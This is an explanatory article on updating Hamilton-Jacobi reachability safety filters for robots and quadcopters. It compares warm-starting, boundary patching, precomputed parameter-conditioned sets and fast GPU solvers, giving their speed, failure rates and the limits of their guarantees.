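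The guarantee assumes that the sensor makes no mistakes within its range, that the robot knows its exact state and that the surroundings are static. If a person steps into space already marked as free, the old safe set is no longer guaranteed to be safe. The hardware test avoided part of the sensing problem. Mapping in real time was too slow and inaccurate, so Bajcsy and colleagues mapped the room in advance and revealed to the robot only the part of the map within its camera's view.

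An engineer can treat wind in the same way, by assuming a high bound at first and lowering it as measurements come in. The bound can be lowered too far, as happened in an experiment with the 2017 framework. A quadcopter began with a cautious bound of 1.5 metres per second squared. After ten seconds of flight, the computer estimated a new bound from the measurements and spent about two seconds recomputing the safe set. The new set was too large, because ten seconds of data had made the disturbance look more predictable than it was. Soon the measured disturbances were repeatedly close to the limits of the new bound, and the safety controller kept the vehicle away from the ground. A third safe set, based on twenty seconds of data, was between the first two in size, and the quadcopter went back to following its planned path.

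## How fast can updates run, and what do the speed-ups cost in rigour?

In 2019, a warm-started update for a ten-variable quadcopter model took 2.8 hours. In 2021, Herbert and colleagues ran a similar update in about two minutes on a 2015 laptop. They split the model into smaller parts, warm-started each part, and solved it on a coarse grid before a fine one.

### From three hours to two minutes

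A grid over all ten variables with 50 points per variable would need about 10¹⁷ points. The 2019 calculations split the model into two horizontal parts and a vertical one, which reduces the total to about 12 million.

Splitting the model loses nothing if the parts are independent, so the model assumes small tilts and no coupling through yaw, the rotation about the vertical axis. The unsafe set has to split in the same way. A room's walls, floor and ceiling can be split because each limits motion in one direction, but a pillar can't, because the quadcopter hits it only when both horizontal coordinates are within the pillar's range at the same time.

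For the third step, Herbert and colleagues ran the warm-started calculation to convergence on a coarse grid, copied the result to the fine grid and ran it to convergence again. The coarse grid handles the large changes cheaply, which leaves only corrections for the fine one. These are the times for an update after the disturbance bound changed:

| Part of the model | Splitting only | With warm start | With coarse grid too |
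|---|---|---|---|
| First horizontal direction | 5,752 s | 659 s | 42 s |
| Second horizontal direction | 5,535 s | 667 s | 80 s |
| Vertical | 1.1 s | 0.4 s | 0.3 s |
| Total | 11,288 s | 1,327 s | 123 s |

Warm-starting alone made the update 8.5 times faster, compared with 1.3 times for the 2019 quadcopter. Only the disturbance bound changed here, and warm-starting had also helped the double integrator most when the disturbance was stronger.

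Starting from a coarse-grid solution can make the final result inexact. Under the 2019 theorem, the calculation recovers the true value function if the starting function is nowhere below it, but a coarse solution may be too low in places. If the fine-grid calculation then converges, its result may be conservative but will not overstate safety, apart from grid error.

Updates took 206.6 seconds on average when they ran during a simulation on a computer that was also doing other work. After the wind rose, the quadcopter therefore had to fall back on a stricter level of the old value function for more than three minutes.

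The new disturbance bound came from a Gaussian process, the type of statistical model used in the 2017 framework. At each state, the bound is the range that contains the disturbance with 99.7 per cent probability under the model. The safety guarantee is only probabilistic because the reachability calculation treats this range as a hard limit, which the disturbance can exceed. The 99.7 per cent applies to each state separately, so the chance that the wind stays within the bound for a whole flight can be lower.

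In a smaller test with a two-variable quadcopter, warm-starting cut the reachability update from 2.43 to 0.71 seconds. The total wait was almost as long as before, because most of it was spent collecting data and fitting the statistical model to learn the bound.

### Repairing only the boundary

A learned value function may be right almost everywhere and wrong in a few places near the edge of the safe set. Tonkens, Toofanian and colleagues (2023), in *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, repair those places and leave most of the function alone. Their algorithm, HJ-Patch, works as follows:

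1. Mark every grid point whose value is close to zero. These points lie near the boundary of the supposed safe set. If a separate check has already confirmed that some of them are safe, leave those out.
2. Apply the shrinking rule to the marked points. A point's value falls if even the best control cannot hold it, and otherwise stays the same.
3. Unmark the points whose values did not fall.
4. Mark the neighbours of the points whose values did fall, provided that they are near the boundary.
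5. Repeat from step 2 until no marked points remain.

The fourth step is needed because the update estimates slopes from neighbouring values, so a drop in one point's value can change the results at its neighbours. An unmarked boundary point has a control that holds its value. This can stop being true only if a neighbour changes, and the algorithm then marks the point again. If the process finishes, it has found the largest region inside the original safe set where the robot can stay forever. HJ-Patch never adds states to the safe set, even when a change would make more states safe.

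Tonkens and colleagues tested it on neural value functions for two simulated quadcopters. The ordinary controller was either a neural network or a standard linear controller. These are the shares of flights that became unsafe despite the safety filter:

| Model and controller | Learned function | After HJ-Patch | After full-grid update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 variables, neural | 66.1% | 4.4% | 2.0% |
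| 4 variables, linear | 52.7% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| 6 variables, neural | 2.3% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| 6 variables, linear | 57.3% | 0.7% | 16.2% |

With four variables, HJ-Patch made 7.3 million updates of single grid points instead of 95 million, a reported 14-fold reduction. With six variables, it made 16 million instead of 1.6 billion, a 100-fold reduction. These are counts of updates, not running times, and HJ-Patch also has to keep track of which points are marked.

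In theory, neither repair should leave any unsafe flights. Tonkens and colleagues attribute those that remained to the coarse grids they chose to make the full-grid update feasible. In one case, the full-grid update produced more unsafe flights than the unrepaired neural network. On a fine grid for a two-variable cruise-control problem, HJ-Patch reduced failures from 14 in 100 to none, with about 2 per cent as many updates as the full-grid method.

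The theorem for HJ-Patch covers only the grid points, but a robot is nearly always between them, where the filter interpolates and the result can be badly wrong. Suppose a pole 10 centimetres wide stands halfway between two grid points 25 centimetres apart. A point-sized robot at rest at either grid point is 7.5 centimetres from the pole, so both values are 7.5. Interpolation also gives 7.5 at the centre of the pole, where the true value is −5.

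Other grid-based reachability methods have the same gap, and researchers usually assume that the grid is fine enough. Tonkens and colleagues describe a way to close the gap by adding an artificial disturbance that grows with the grid spacing and with how sharply the value's rate of change can vary. This makes the result more conservative, and on a coarse grid the extra disturbance might leave little of the safe set.

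### Trials on moving robots

All these timings and failure rates come from simulations. In *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, Tonkens and colleagues used two real robots, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal and a small Crazyflie quadcopter. They modelled each with four state variables, the most for which they updated a value function during motion.

In the first experiment, Tonkens and colleagues knocked a block into the Jackal's path. The robot backed up and took another route to its goal, while a version that received no information about the change hit the block. Results were similar across five trials. In the second, a quadcopter flew round an obstacle that hid another one hanging behind it. It avoided the hidden obstacle in all ten flights, while the version without new observations hit it every time. In the third, a fan blew across a narrow passage. The quadcopter got through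 in nine of ten flights, while the version that assumed still air failed every time. Tonkens and colleagues suspect that uneven airflow from the fan caused the one failure.

Motion-capture cameras tracked the robots' positions, and the researchers simulated the sensors that revealed obstacles and wind. They had also fitted disturbance bounds for different fan speeds beforehand, so the quadcopter only had to switch to a known bound when it met the wind.

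A desktop computer with a powerful graphics processor updated the value function two to five times per second, while the safety filter ran 50 times per second. Each update added 0.1 seconds of lookahead, so a second of computing added only 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. At that rate, computing a correct value function for the robot with failing brakes, which needs four seconds of lookahead, would take 8 to 20 seconds. The quadcopter needed much less lookahead, and its value function converged again in under two seconds after the hidden obstacle appeared.

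That trial also treated unseen space as free, the opposite of the cautious assumption that Bajcsy and colleagues made. Finding the obstacle was therefore an adverse change, and the guarantee didn't cover the time before the new calculation converged. The evidence for safety during that time comes from ten flights, all successful, which is compatible at 95 per cent confidence with a true failure rate of up to about 26 per cent.

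The hardware trials compared warm-starting only with a robot that didn't respond to such changes, so they show that a robot needs to respond, but not that warm-starting is the best way to do it. The simulations included stronger alternatives. In one, a Jackal discovered obstacles with a short-range laser scanner and had to keep moving at 0.1 metres per second or more. Recalculating from scratch was too slow and led to collisions.

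Combining a separate value function for each obstacle also led to collisions. Each function is computed as if the robot had only one obstacle to avoid, but the robot may need to turn left to avoid one and right to avoid another. HJ-Patch prevented a collision in nine runs out of ten on an ordinary processor, and a communication delay appears from the logs to have caused the collision in the tenth. RefineCBF was fast enough only with a graphics processor.

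In another simulation, a quadcopter with a forward-facing camera had to reach a goal behind an obstacle. A filter whose fixed emergency manoeuvre was to stop and hover kept it safe but left it stuck. With refineCBF, it flew over the obstacle as the camera revealed more free space.

Tonkens and colleagues list the idealized sensors, the need for an accurate model and the limit on state variables as the main weaknesses. They don't report grid sizes, which makes it hard to compare their update times with those of other solvers or to judge the grid error.

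### Computing the answers beforehand

Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, consider warm-starting too slow for real-time use. They do the slow calculation before the robot sets out. Any quantity that might change, such as the wind limit or the size of an obstacle, becomes an extra input to the value function, and a neural network learns the function over the whole range of that quantity. When the quantity changes, the robot looks up the new value almost instantly. Training took 75 minutes for a problem with three state variables and one changing quantity. The largest example had twelve inputs in total.

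The engineer must know in advance what can change and by how much, because the network has learned nothing about other changes. Borquez and colleagues tested the method only in simulation and offer no formal guarantee, because the network's output may be wrong.

One of their examples also shows the limits of instant updating. An aircraft-like vehicle pursued by another loses half its turning ability, which suddenly puts its state inside the backward reachable tube. The updated controller evades the pursuer for as long as it can, but the vehicle escapes only because its turning ability returns in time.

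A value function chosen for the wind a drone measures now may not keep it safe if the wind varies from place to place. A drone above a city may measure a light breeze and look up the value function for light wind, which assumes the wind will stay light. If it then descends between two buildings, where the wind is stronger, it may no longer be able to climb out. *From Space to Time* (Tonkens, Yip and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Herbert's group, treats this variation as wind that strengthens over time. Its method, SPACE2TIME, requires the drone to be able to reach a fallback region, such as the open air above the buildings, before the wind could reach its maximum.

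Suppose the maximum disturbance is 0.75 and the current disturbance is 0.25, growing by 0.25 per second. The maximum could arrive in two seconds, so the drone may continue only if it can get back to the fallback region within that time, even as the wind strengthens. The engineer has to know the maximum disturbance, a limit on how sharply it varies in space, the map of obstacles and a fallback region where the drone can stay safe in the worst wind.

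If the filter always assumed the fastest possible growth, this reasoning would guarantee safety, provided the value function was correct. Tonkens and colleagues found that assumption too restrictive, so the filter uses recent measurements of the growth instead. The guarantee then fails if the wind strengthens faster than expected from those measurements. The evidence for this version is empirical.

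In 50 simulated flights with random wind, the simple lookup failed in 96 per cent of flights and SPACE2TIME in 2 per cent when the value functions came from a grid. A filter that assumed the worst wind everywhere never failed, but it often kept the drone near its starting region. With neural networks instead of grids, the simple lookup failed in 90 per cent of flights and SPACE2TIME in 34 per cent. Many of those SPACE2TIME failures happened outside the windy areas, where the network was inaccurate.

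On a real quadcopter with a six-variable model, SPACE2TIME succeeded in all five flights, while simple lookup succeeded in one of five. Tonkens and colleagues simulated the wind by adding it to the measured velocities, because real fans destabilized the drone and they could not measure the airflow reliably. They also acknowledge that the method is inherently conservative, because it reduces wind in several directions to a single time limit, set by the worst combination of strength and growth.

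Derajić limits the errors a neural network can cause by having it learn only a non-negative correction, which is subtracted from the distance l. The result never exceeds l, so the network cannot classify the inside of a known obstacle as safe, however inaccurate it is. But it can still classify a robot outside the obstacle as safe when the robot is moving too fast to stop.

### Starting over sixty times a second

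Derajić considers the full calculation too expensive to repeat for every new view of the surroundings. For small models, a solver from the same year makes this much less true. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, rewrote the standard method for graphics processors and started every calculation from l:

| Problem | Grid points per variable | Time | Solves per second |
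|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, 3 variables | 51 | 8.9 ms | 112 |
| Pursuit, 4 variables | 31 | 16.4 ms | 61 |
| Pursuit, 4 variables | 51 | 222 ms | 4.5 |

On an embedded computer small enough for a robot, the 31-point problem with four variables still ran 19 times per second. The engineer needs a model of the robot beforehand, but not a list of possible changes, because the next calculation can include a new wind limit or obstacle.

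At these speeds, warm-starting is much less useful for models with up to four variables, because the time it saves matters less when a complete solution takes 16 milliseconds. A fresh calculation also can't get stuck at old values, and it needs no special treatment for mixed changes. The finding that starting over is too slow for a Jackal therefore depends on the solver and the grid as well as the method.

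The speed-ups can also reduce accuracy. A grid of 31 points across a six-metre room has points 20 centimetres apart, so it can miss the pole in the earlier example. The standard method provably approaches the true value function as the grid becomes finer, but this does not bound the error on a particular coarse grid. Weekly and Bayen checked their results against an existing solver. With default settings, their backward reachable tube for the four-variable problem was about 7 per cent smaller than the solver's, mainly because the two programs handled numerical smoothing and the edges of the grid differently. With matching settings, the sizes agreed to within 0.6 per cent. Using 32-bit numbers for speed changed the classification of up to 0.1 per cent of grid cells, and they advise treating a thin band along the boundary as uncertain.

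Each solution also guarantees safety only for a fixed time horizon. Warm-starting from a region already known to be safe forever avoids this limit. But as it stands, the new solver could start from an old value function only after an adverse change, not a favourable one, because it can lower values but never raise them.

Warm-starting could still help with larger models. If the time per grid point stayed the same, adding a fifth variable with 31 points would raise the computation time from 16 milliseconds to half a second, and adding a sixth would raise it to about 16 seconds. Weekly and Bayen have not tested the solver in a safety filter. They propose comparing it with precomputed and neural value functions on a robot whose disturbances change during its mission.
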